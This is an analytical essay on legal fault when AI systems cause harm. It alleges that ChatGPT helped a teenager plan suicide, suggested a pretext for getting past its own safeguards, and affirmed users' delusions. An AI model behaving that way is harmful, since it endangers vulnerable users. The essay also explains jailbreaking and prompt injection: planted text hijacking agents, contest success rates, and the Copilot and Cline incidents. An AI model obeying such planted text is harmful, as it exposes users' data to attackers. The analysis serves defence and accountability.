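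### Whether supervised automation invites inattention

Some critics think the law misunderstands what these drivers do. A system that steers and brakes well for hours gives its driver almost nothing to do except wait for a rare mistake, and people are bad at that. The law professor Cassandra Burke Robertson argues in *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (2024) that carmakers are probably wrong to hold the driver fully responsible whenever such a system fails. They advertise to win drivers' trust, and a driver who has relaxed cannot always take over in time. Burke Robertson would have the carmaker and the driver share liability.

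In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology and its maker, even when the operator had little control. The Tempe crash fits the description fairly well. The Uber operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors had decided years earlier not to charge the company.

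NHTSA came close to the same view in April 2024, when it closed an investigation of Autopilot. It had reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a part. The agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much it allowed them to do.

Carmakers reply that they tell drivers to stay attentive and that drivers choose not to. The Washington Legal Foundation says Tesla studied how drivers behaved with Autopilot on and kept improving its warnings. A driver who looks for a phone at 62 mph is doing something everyone knows is dangerous, with or without automation. Carmakers also worry that having to pay for such conduct would lead them to remove features that prevent crashes.

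That reply justifies giving the driver a share of the fault, and in McGee's case a large one, but not all of it. If thousands of drivers misuse a system in the same way, its maker must expect others to do the same.

It is less clear how much a better design would help. In a 2022 IIHS survey, 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users. Super Cruise had the camera and the road limits that the *Benavides* plaintiffs wanted. Its users may have trusted it because those features made it safer, and drivers who feel comfortable don't necessarily look away from the road. Even so, the survey is a reason to doubt that a camera alone would prevent overconfidence.

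The driver's share of fault should also depend on how far their behaviour was a response to the design. A driver whose attention drifts for a few seconds after an hour of smooth motorway driving is doing what most people would do. McGee was speeding through an intersection with his head down, which few drivers would do even with Autopilot on.

### The wrongful-death suits against OpenAI

Chatbot companies train their systems to refuse dangerous requests and to direct people in distress towards help. Deliberately evading these safeguards is called jailbreaking, and OpenAI has made such evasion by a user part of its defence in the most prominent lawsuit over ChatGPT.

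Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that he began using ChatGPT for help with schoolwork in September 2024, and that over the following months it encouraged him towards suicide and helped him plan it.

OpenAI denied causing the death. In a passage quoted by Futurism, its lawyers added that if anything could be called a cause, the causes included Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Of these labels, only "unforeseeable" could defeat the claim by itself. Under the others, he would at most bear a share of the fault.

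OpenAI also relied on its terms, which require users to follow policies that forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. It cited a clause limiting its liability and said Adam had ignored repeated prompts to seek help (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, 2025). The policy against self-harm makes "unforeseeable" hard to defend, since it shows that OpenAI had foreseen that people might turn to ChatGPT when they were suicidal.

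OpenAI can still argue that it did not foresee how Adam would get past its safeguards, but in the Kia case the Sixth Circuit did not require the company to have foreseen the exact method of theft. Adam's parents allege that the chatbot itself suggested a harmless-sounding purpose that would make such requests acceptable. If they can prove this, OpenAI will have difficulty calling what Adam did evasion. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management (2025)).

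OpenAI also makes an argument about causation. It says Adam had a history of depression and suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT and was taking a medicine that could make such thoughts worse, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. The chat logs OpenAI filed in support are under seal. His history could weaken the claim that ChatGPT caused his death, but it isn't evidence of misuse. It may even help his parents' case, because a chatbot with many millions of users will inevitably have some who are already ill.

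No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence yet. On 3 February, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) coordinated *Raine* with 11 other California cases, which OpenAI supported and Adam's parents opposed. Until a new judge took charge, the order paused all 12 cases and barred OpenAI from making further challenges to the complaints. By 1 December 2026, the number of coordinated cases had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

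The closest ruling so far came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product-liability claims against another company, Character Technologies, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the company's chatbot app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce a verdict on fault.

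State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, and they point out that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent. These suits could produce evidence about how often users get past the safeguards and what OpenAI knew about it, though they will not divide fault for any one death.

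### When the user harms someone else

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in state court, alleging that ChatGPT told Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". About three weeks later the administrator of Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, alleging that the chatbot had confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes both lawsuits.

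OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second suit because it was too similar to the first. Seeborg refused, Courthouse News reported, because the state case might not settle everything in the federal one. The two suits share most of their facts, but Soelberg's conduct counts directly against only his own estate. His mother did nothing wrong, so his conduct cannot reduce the total her estate may recover, only the part OpenAI has to pay.

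Suppose a jury values a death at $5 million, including $1 million in economic loss, and assigns 70% of the fault to the user and 30% to the company.

| Who is suing | The company owes in California | The company owes in a state with a modified rule and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| The family of a blameless victim | $2.2 million | $1.5 million |
| The user's own family | $1.5 million | $0 |

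The California figure for the victim's family is higher because the company must cover all of the economic loss and 30% of the rest.

The terms of use hardly matter in cases like these. Adams never accepted them, and the chatbot allegedly agreed with a deluded man without his having to evade any safeguards. In a similar lawsuit filed in April 2026, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions while he used it to harass her. The man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, allegedly came to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea. OpenAI had suspended his account. A California judge ordered the company to keep it blocked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

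OpenAI's defence changes when the victim is someone other than the user. A woman has sued it in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. The strength of that reply will depend on what he typed. A company has little reason to suspect a user who asks ordinary questions about a campus, but much more if the user describes a plan to hurt people there.

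### Whether a jailbreak should count as the user's fault

An adult who deliberately defeats a chatbot's safeguards to get dangerous instructions, and is then injured while following them, should bear a large share of the fault. Nobody has yet built safeguards that always work. If evasion never counted against the user, companies would have a strong reason to refuse far more requests, including those from novelists, nurses and worried parents.

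That reasoning depends on the evasion being difficult and deliberate. A user who spends hours working out how to defeat a safeguard knows that the company does not want the chatbot to answer, but one who rephrases a question, or gives an excuse that many honest people would also give, may hardly notice the safeguard. Easy evasion is also easier to foresee, and it may show that the company could have had a better safeguard at little cost. Evidence of how rival chatbots respond to the same approach would help a jury, much as the immobilisers in other manufacturers' cars did in the Kia litigation.

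Some safeguards fail even when the user has not tried to evade them. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which a user can have without jailbreaking anything. People in a crisis are especially likely to have long conversations, so the protection may be weakest for the users who need it most.

A child who evades a safeguard should usually bear less of the fault than an adult would, because a California jury would judge a 16-year-old by the standard for that age. The same rule would apply to the girl in Santa Monica. Teenagers test limits, and a company that lets them use its product knows this. Breaching the terms of use adds little to their fault, since minors can usually cancel the contract.

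The hardest cases involve users in a crisis. In *Bexiga v. Havir* (1972), an 18-year-old lost fingers when a punch press with no safety device crushed his hand. New Jersey's highest court refused to let the manufacturer blame him for carelessness, because the purpose of a safety device would have been to prevent that kind of accident. The court extended this reasoning to self-harm in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), in which a hospital patient had jumped from a window after a drug overdose. The hospital staff could not blame her, because their duty included protecting her from herself.

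A safeguard against self-harm exists for people who are thinking about it, and some of them will try to get past it. Treating that attempt as their fault would excuse the company in the situation the safeguard was meant for. OpenAI could answer that a hospital has staff who can watch a patient in its care, whereas OpenAI provides a general service to hundreds of millions of people it never meets. This is a good argument against giving a chatbot company all of a hospital's duties, but it is much weaker once the company's own systems have flagged a particular user as being in danger. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If that is true, a jury could reasonably assign him a very small share of the fault or none, even if he did evade a safeguard.

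When a jailbreak harms someone other than the user, it raises the user's share of the fault but doesn't weaken the victim's case for compensation. A fraudster who defeats a chatbot's safeguards to rob a pensioner should bear most of the fault. The company should still bear some if its safeguards were carelessly weak, because they exist to stop dishonest users, who can be expected to try to get round them. In a state with several liability, though, if the fraudster is 90% at fault, the pensioner can claim only 10% of the loss from the company and must seek the rest from the fraudster, who is usually hard to find.

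## Outsiders who trick an AI system: prompt injection

In prompt injection, an outsider makes an AI system misbehave by planting text in a web page, email or document that the system reads while working for someone else and follows as though it were an instruction. The user has usually done little or nothing wrong. The attacker never has to use the system and is often impossible to find, whereas a fraudster who jailbreaks a chatbot at least has an account that the company can trace.

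Prompt injection is most dangerous with AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks for a user. A hijacked agent with access to someone's email and files can send them to a stranger, which can do more harm than a bad answer from a hijacked chatbot.

### Why a language model can mistake text for an order

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares prompt injection with an older weakness. David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-security agency, wrote the piece in December 2025. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a website form, and a badly written site runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the site's own command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command.

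A language model has no such separation. The developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach it as one stream of text, and it predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the text that came from outside, or train the model to give some parts of the text priority. These measures make an attack less likely to work but can't guarantee that it fails. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant could hide a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model might do so.

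David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant that outsiders may always be able to trick into misusing its access. He advises builders to limit the damage a tricked model can do and to distrust any product that claims to stop these attacks completely.

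A jailbreak exploits some of the same weaknesses in a model, but it is the user's own act and can count against the user's claim. In a prompt injection the user is usually a victim, and often doesn't know that anything has happened. (Security specialists sometimes call a user's attempt to override a system's rules "direct" prompt injection and planted text "indirect". Here the term means only planted text.)

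### How often the attacks work

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, mostly from 2025, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

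In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also gave no sign of it. In one, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. A user who receives a normal-looking summary can hardly be blamed for not noticing the attack. The user may also discover the loss months later, when the company's logs are the only evidence of how it happened.

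The contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, not as the frequency of real attacks.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, includes results on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's later contests. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports Anthropic's results on Gray Swan's test, and VentureBeat gives older figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

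| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Chance that at least one succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The two companies may not have used the same set of attacks, so comparing each model with its predecessor is safer than comparing it with its rival. Both companies cut their rates by more than half. Anthropic also reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September models describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the outside test.

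Repeated attempts can make prompt injection much more likely to succeed. Against Opus 4.6 without safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, but the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. Someone who plants text on a public website can try many times, and Anthropic points out that every page, embedded document and advertisement a browser agent loads could carry instructions.

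Even a very low success rate can mean many successful attacks on a widely used agent. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of planted instructions, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, about 2,100 of every million such attacks would succeed. But these were test attacks, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes, about the earlier model's results, that the percentages are not the probability of a real breach.

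Companies that build on older or cheaper models face a larger risk. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests that included such models, attackers compromised an average of 19.6% of runs as judged by another language model, or 15.4% as measured by an automatic check.

AI systems are quickly becoming less vulnerable to prompt injection, but nobody promises to eliminate the vulnerability. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

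### Two incidents

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a business's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it might read the email and leak confidential material, even if the employee had clicked nothing. Aim Security had told Microsoft about the flaw months earlier. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. Without a loss, nobody had a negligence claim, even if the design was careless.

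An attack on users of Cline, an AI coding tool, did more harm. Cline had set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on its public code page. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that someone could use a report to hijack the agent and expose the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Khan says he warned the company privately, heard nothing for weeks and then published his findings on 9 February 2026. Cline quickly removed the agent but left one exposed credential working. Eight days later somebody used it to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. People downloaded that version about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. Cline also cancelled the credential and changed how it publishes releases.

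OpenClaw is not malicious in itself, so most users probably lost little more than the time it took to remove it. If one of them had suffered a serious loss, the attacker would bear much of the fault. Cline's share could still be large, because it had received a specific warning and had not finished acting on it. That is much better evidence of carelessness than the fact that its agent could be tricked, since every agent can be. The users had only installed an update from the usual place.

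### What data-breach law says about the duty to guard information

Suppose a bakery subscribes to a bookkeeping service that offers an AI agent built on another company's model. The owner gives the agent access to all the bakery's files and asks it to find a cheaper flour supplier. The agent reads a web page containing planted instructions and sends the bakery's payroll and bank file to a stranger, who uses it to steal $100,000. The bookkeeping service is the deployer, the model's maker is the developer, and the bakery is the customer.

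No court appears to have ruled on who pays for a loss caused by prompt injection. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, describes responsibility for the acts of AI agents as unsettled. Foley & Lardner, another firm, is unsure whether failing to test a system against prompt injection would be negligence, a product defect or something legislators have yet to define. The closest precedents are data breach cases, in which a criminal also exploits a company's weak security.

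Justia's *Dittman v. UPMC (majority)* sets out the leading decision, a 2018 ruling by Pennsylvania's Supreme Court. Hackers allegedly stole the names, bank details and tax forms of all 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital group, and used them to file false tax returns. UPMC had required employees to provide this information and allegedly stored it without proper encryption or firewalls. The court held that by collecting and storing the data, UPMC had created the risk of a breach and owed the employees reasonable care.

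UPMC argued that the hackers' crime was a superseding cause. The court replied that the theft was within the risk UPMC had allegedly created by storing the data insecurely. A company that gives an agent access to private files and lets it read the open web could expect the same answer. But the court ruled in *Dittman* before any trial, so it had to assume that the employees' allegations were true and did not decide whether UPMC had been careless.

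The employees had lost money but had not been physically hurt, and courts in many states often reject negligence claims for purely financial harm under the economic loss doctrine. They worry that such claims could be almost unlimited and that people would use them to escape the terms of their contracts. Pennsylvania's court allowed the claim because UPMC's duty to protect the data existed independently of any contract.

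The bakery could find that test harder to pass than UPMC's employees did. The bookkeeping service would argue that any duty to protect the file comes from its contract with the bakery, so the bakery must sue under the contract and accept its limits. The bakery has no contract with the developer, but it would have to persuade a court that a model's maker owes a duty to its customers' customers. The people on the payroll would be in the best position, because their details were in the stolen file, they never agreed to the service's terms, and they had no control over what the agent could open.

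Ropes & Gray (2019), a law firm, called *Dittman* the first state supreme court decision to formally recognise this duty. Washington Legal Foundation (2019) thought the decision might become an outlier, because appeal courts in other states had reasoned the other way. The law has stayed divided. Georgia's Supreme Court held in 2019 that a state agency had no general duty to protect personal information, after an employee mistakenly emailed thousands of people's details. But in 2023 a federal appeals court applying Georgia law let a former employee sue a retailer over a ransomware attack, because the retailer had collected his data as his employer and should have expected hackers. An Illinois appeal court also recognised a duty in 2023, after the legislature had strengthened the state's data-protection law.

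Victims also need an actual loss. The US Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that the risk of future harm alone does not entitle someone to damages in federal court. The bakery's $100,000 loss from the theft would meet that requirement, but an employee who only fears identity theft might have difficulty.

The problem of purely financial loss would not arise if a prompt injection caused physical injury. For example, if planted text made a delivery robot run into someone, the victim could bring an ordinary negligence claim.

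### Whether using a system with a known weakness is careless in itself

If nobody can fix prompt injection, a victim might argue that a company is negligent as soon as it gives an agent access to both private files and untrusted web pages. David C partly supports this view, advising that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Willison (2026), the programmer who named prompt injection, accepts that training has made attacks much harder. He still would not recommend deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, and says that 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a better attacker would also fail.

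The companies could not plausibly call prompt injection attacks unforeseeable, because they publish the attacks' success rates and some pay outsiders to find new ones. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection and other leading developers are sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes for prompt injections against agents already in commercial use.

Taking a risk is not negligent merely because the danger was foreseeable. Carmakers know that some of their cars will crash, but the law requires only reasonable care. In the UPMC case, a lower appeal court took this reasoning too far. It saw no need to make employers pay for better security when "there was no true way to prevent data breaches altogether". A dissenting judge replied that a duty can be worth imposing even if it does not prevent all harm. The state's Supreme Court then recognised the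 duty, so in Pennsylvania at least, the impossibility of perfect security does not excuse poor security.

Which precautions are reasonable depends on what an agent could do if someone hijacked it. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, warns about agents that can reach private data, read untrusted material and communicate with the outside world. An agent with only two of these abilities is much less useful to a thief. The bookkeeping service gave its agent all three. The agent did not need access to the payroll to search for flour, and asking the owner to approve each outgoing file would have taken a few seconds. A jury could reasonably call the service careless even if it had used the most robust model available.

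Suppose instead that the service had limited the agent to the files it needed and made it ask before sending anything outside the bakery. If a skilled attacker had still got around these safeguards, the service would probably not have been negligent, and the bakery could not recover damages from it on that ground. This leaves some victims uncompensated, but the alternative is to make the service pay for crimes it had taken reasonable care to prevent.

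The deployer's choice of model would also count, since test results can show that a safer one was available. Deployers can't be expected to change models within days of each release, but by the end of 2026 it would be hard to justify giving a model that performs badly on these tests access to bank details.

The Frontier Model Forum's division of duties gives a jury some basis for assigning shares of fault. Developers should keep improving their models' resistance to prompt injection. Deployers should restrict what agents can reach and watch for unusual behaviour. Users decide how much access to grant, and more access increases the potential damage. But the bakery's owner should bear only a small share, because she had probably accepted the settings suggested on the service's setup screen and knew far less about the risk than either company did.

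### The missing attacker's share

Assume the bakery's negligence claim succeeds and the attacker is never found. The jury assigns 70% of the fault to the attacker, 15% to the bookkeeping service, 10% to the developer and 5% to the bakery. In a state with comparative negligence, the bakery may recover up to $95,000 of its $100,000 loss, but the amount it collects depends mainly on who bears the attacker's $70,000 share.

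| Rule | From the deployer alone | From the deployer and developer together |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with a 50% threshold | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $95,000 | $95,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

Under several liability, the bakery bears the attacker's share, so it ends up with 75% of the loss even though it was only 5% at fault. A 50% threshold does not help, because neither company's share comes close to it. Under joint and several liability, either company can owe the full $95,000, even the developer, which was only 10% at fault. California applies that rule to economic losses, which are the only losses in this claim. In Virginia, which keeps contributory negligence, the owner's one careless permission would bar the bakery from recovering anything.

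Some states reach a middle result by spreading an uncollectible share over everyone else at fault, including the victim. The two companies and the bakery were at fault in the ratio 15 to 10 to 5, so the bakery would bear a sixth of the attacker's $70,000, about $11,700, in addition to its own $5,000. It would recover about $83,300.

These figures also assume that the jury may assign the attacker a share of the fault. States differ on whether a jury may assign fault to an unidentified person, and on whether it may compare a deliberate crime with carelessness. If the jury had to leave the attacker out, the ratio of 15 to 10 to 5 would become shares of 50%, 33.3% and 16.7%, and the bakery would again recover about $83,300, even under several liability.

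### Paying for the crime one should have prevented

Under section 14 of the Restatement's volume on apportionment, a party that is liable because it failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. If this rule applied to the bookkeeping service, the service would owe $85,000 instead of $15,000, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability. The bakery could also collect $10,000 from the developer, for a total of $95,000. If section 14 covered the developer too, the developer could owe up to $80,000, but the bakery still could not recover more than $95,000.

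*Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (FindLaw) shows how much the rule can matter. James Santelli was robbed and murdered in an Indianapolis motel in 2005. About a month earlier, the motel's owner had hired the murderer as a maintenance man without asking about his criminal record and given him a master keycard. The man left after two days but kept the card, which still worked. There had also been four armed robberies at the motel in under four years. The jury valued the loss at $2.07 million and put 97% of the fault on the murderer, 2% on the owner and 1% on Santelli, so the owner owed Santelli's estate only $41,400. Under section 14, the owner would have owed about $2.05 million.

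Indiana's Supreme Court rejected section 14 in 2013. A state statute defined fault to include intentional acts, and the court had already held that the statute abolished joint and several liability. The statute also barred contribution, so the motel owner could not have made the murderer repay any of his share. Utah's highest court similarly held that juries there must include intentional wrongs when they divide fault.

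Courts in Kansas, Florida and Tennessee, by contrast, have refused to let a careless defendant reduce its share of the fault by pointing to a crime it had a duty to prevent. In 2023, Florida's legislature partly reversed this rule in Florida, for owners of commercial property whose visitors are victims of crime.

The argument for section 14 is that a guard's duty does little good if the intruder's guilt can excuse almost all of the guard's negligence. When fault is divided as the Indiana jury divided it, the motel owner pays less if the crime is worse. A company that sells an agent with safeguards against planted instructions has promised to deal with this kind of wrongdoer. It can raise its prices or buy insurance to cover the cost, and the bakery can't easily do either.

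The argument against applying section 14 here is that the bookkeeping service would pay 85% of a loss for which it was 15% at fault. If the murderer used a keycard, the motel owner could have prevented that break-in by cancelling it, but no safeguard stops every prompt injection. However, section 14 would apply only if the service were found careless, so the service would not be liable for a weakness that nobody could remove.

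The rule fits the deployer better than the developer. The deployer chose which files the agent could open and where it could send them. The developer made a general-purpose model and may have known nothing about the bakery. A court could reasonably hold that the developer had a duty to make the model harder to trick, but no duty to protect every customer's files from theft. The case against the developer would be stronger if it had advertised the model as safe for browsing with access to private accounts.

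Even if a court rejects section 14, victims can recover more than Santelli's estate first did. The trial judge thought the motel owner's 2% share was far too low and ordered a new trial on the fault shares. The Supreme Court upheld that order and noted that an Indiana jury may blame a careless business more than an intentional wrongdoer if the business's carelessness did more to cause the harm. A jury in the bakery case could likewise decide that an attack on a public web page was almost certain and that the agent's unnecessary access turned it into a $100,000 loss. If the jury assigned 50% of the fault to the service, the bakery would recover $50,000 from the service under several liability.

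### Contracts that move the loss

Developers and deployers can agree in advance which of them will bear losses like the bakery's. Frankfurt Kurnit expects many of the first big disputes over AI agents to be between businesses and their suppliers. A deployer may demand an indemnity, a promise by the developer to cover claims against the deployer. The developer may refuse responsibility for security failures, cap its liability or require the deployer to have a person approve the agent's actions.

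Suppose the bookkeeping service pays the bakery $95,000 under joint and several liability. If the two companies split the attacker's share in proportion to their own fault, the service could claim $38,000 from the developer: the developer's own $10,000 plus $28,000 of the attacker's $70,000. But if their contract caps every claim against the developer at a year's fees of $6,000, the service bears $89,000 of the loss. If the service had negotiated a full indemnity from the developer, it would bear none of the loss.

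A requirement that a person approve each action can also shift the blame. If the service had switched approvals off to make its agent more convenient, the developer could point to that breach. If the service kept them on and the owner clicked "yes" without looking, both companies might blame her. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may ignore approval prompts or click through them, which creates an illusion of oversight. A jury should give the owner's click little weight if the prompt appeared dozens of times a day or did not make clear that a payroll file was about to leave the business.

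Contracts between the two companies do not bind the bakery, its employees or government regulators, and Frankfurt Kurnit think courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer from a company that designed or controlled the agent. The bakery's own contract with the service threatens its claim more, because American courts are much more willing to enforce a damages cap when one business sues another over lost money than when a product has injured someone. If the service's terms limit claims to $1,200 in fees, the bakery might collect only $1,200 from the service, whatever share of fault the jury assigned.

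An indemnity also helps only if the company that gave it can pay. Suppose the bookkeeping service had promised to cover the developer's losses and then gone bankrupt after thefts from several customers. In a state with joint and several liability, the developer would still owe the bakery $95,000 and would have nobody to recover it from.

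## Laws that limit the defence that someone else was at fault

In many American states, a company can subtract a motorist's or hacker's share of the fault from what it owes, and the victim bears that share if the wrongdoer is missing or has no money. European law mostly rules this out for defective products, and Britain has a similar rule for self-driving cars. California and Colorado passed laws on AI liability in 2025 and 2026, but these would change little after a crash.

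### The European directive on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm their defective products cause, whether or not anyone was careless. It covers products that first go on the market from 9 December 2026. Under Article 13, the manufacturer's liability "is not reduced or disallowed" because a third party's act also helped cause the damage. A court may, however, reduce or refuse compensation if the victim's own fault contributed to the damage.

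The 1985 directive that this one replaces already had the rule on third parties, but the new directive expressly counts software as a product, so the rule now clearly applies to a chatbot or a taxi's driving software. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only 33% of the $129 million in compensation because the jury assigned the other 67% of the fault to the driver, George McGee. Under the directive, McGee would have been a third party, and Tesla would have been liable for all the compensation if a court had found the car defective. The total would probably have been much smaller, though, because European courts award far less for pain and suffering.

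A manufacturer can still deny that its product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. If a court decided that McGee would have crashed however well Tesla had designed the car, Article 13 would not help the victims. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking account of reasonably foreseeable use. Other people's wrongdoing can also affect whether a product is defective. The public can expect a driverless taxi to cope with ordinary jaywalking, but perhaps not with someone who leaps out from behind a lorry a few feet ahead.

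The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once a victim presents a plausible claim, the company must disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. In technically complex cases where proof is excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely for the court to presume it. The company can rebut either presumption. These rules would help a driver who hit a robotaxi from behind and believed its sensor recordings would show that it had braked for no reason.

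### Hackers, updates and contracts

A hacker is also a third party. If a hacker plants text that makes a delivery robot run into someone, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by the hacker's share of the fault, provided the weakness made the robot defective. When courts decide whether it was defective, they must consider any cybersecurity rules that bear on safety. They will also have to decide whether a weakness that nobody can fully remove counts as a defect. The public can expect the usual precautions against this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, but probably not perfect resistance. A product is not defective solely because a better one exists, so a rival's more robust model would not be enough to prove a defect.

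Manufacturers can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the product went on the market, but not if the defect came from software, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product was still within their control. Being able to supply updates counts as control, so most AI companies have it. A company that ignored a new attack for months could not defend itself by showing that its model resisted every attack known at launch.

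Another defence applies if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Prompt injection is too well known for this defence to apply.

Companies cannot use contracts to limit what they owe a victim under the directive. If a developer and a deployer are both liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the whole sum from either, and the two companies can then settle their shares between themselves. A small software supplier can protect itself by having the manufacturer that uses its software waive the right to claim the money back.

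The directive would not help the bakery that lost $100,000 to a prompt injection. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, excluding property and data used for work. Money stolen from a business account is not covered, so the bakery would have to rely on its contract or on national law. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for claims against chatbot companies.

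Every member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, of which Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot sue a private company under the directive and must use the older national rules in the meantime.

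### The AI Act's duties on misuse and manipulation

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and sell AI systems. It relies mainly on regulators and fines, and has no rules for compensating victims. But two of its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education, concern other people's wrongdoing.

The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the rule on risk management, requires a company to estimate the risks from using its system as intended and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The drafting is uneven, because one paragraph requires measures only against the risks of intended use, while a later one requires the company to reduce all the risks it has identified and evaluated, as far as is technically feasible, which would include those from misuse. The duty covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design or by giving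 users information.

The second duty, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, is to make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people. The systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities, including with inputs designed to make a model go wrong. That description fits prompt injection. Security measures only have to suit the circumstances and the risks, so a successful attack does not prove a breach of the duty.

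Neither duty applies yet. Both now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, were already in force and were not postponed.

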